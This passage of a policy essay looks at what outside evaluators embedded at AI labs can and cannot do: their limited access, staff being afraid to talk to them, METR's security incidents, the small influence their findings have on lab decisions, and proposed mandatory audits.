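Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the plan falls short of Altman's promise because the assessors do not get the access an employee has. He seems right about the difference. A narrow assignment has advantages, such as a clear question and an end date, but it will miss problems nobody thought to include. The June alert at OpenAI might have been one of them.

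Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed this. A lab has to protect its secrets, and nobody independent has established what the two men shared. But Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. If that is true, it harms the evaluators' work whatever the reason for the dismissals.

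Letting outsiders in also creates risks. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a digital key to publicly available models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds secrets from both Anthropic and OpenAI will be an attractive target. Since both labs rely on METR, a blind spot in its methods could affect both.

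Even a well-informed evaluator may not change what a lab does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. Under these voluntary arrangements, an evaluator can publish a warning, but the lab decides whether to continue training or release the model. Publication puts some pressure on the lab, especially if customers or regulators read the report.

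A legal requirement for outside audits would make it harder for a lab to drop an evaluator whose findings it disliked. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. Their usefulness will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether the auditors check more than the documents they receive. Barings' outside auditors accepted documents that Leeson had forged.
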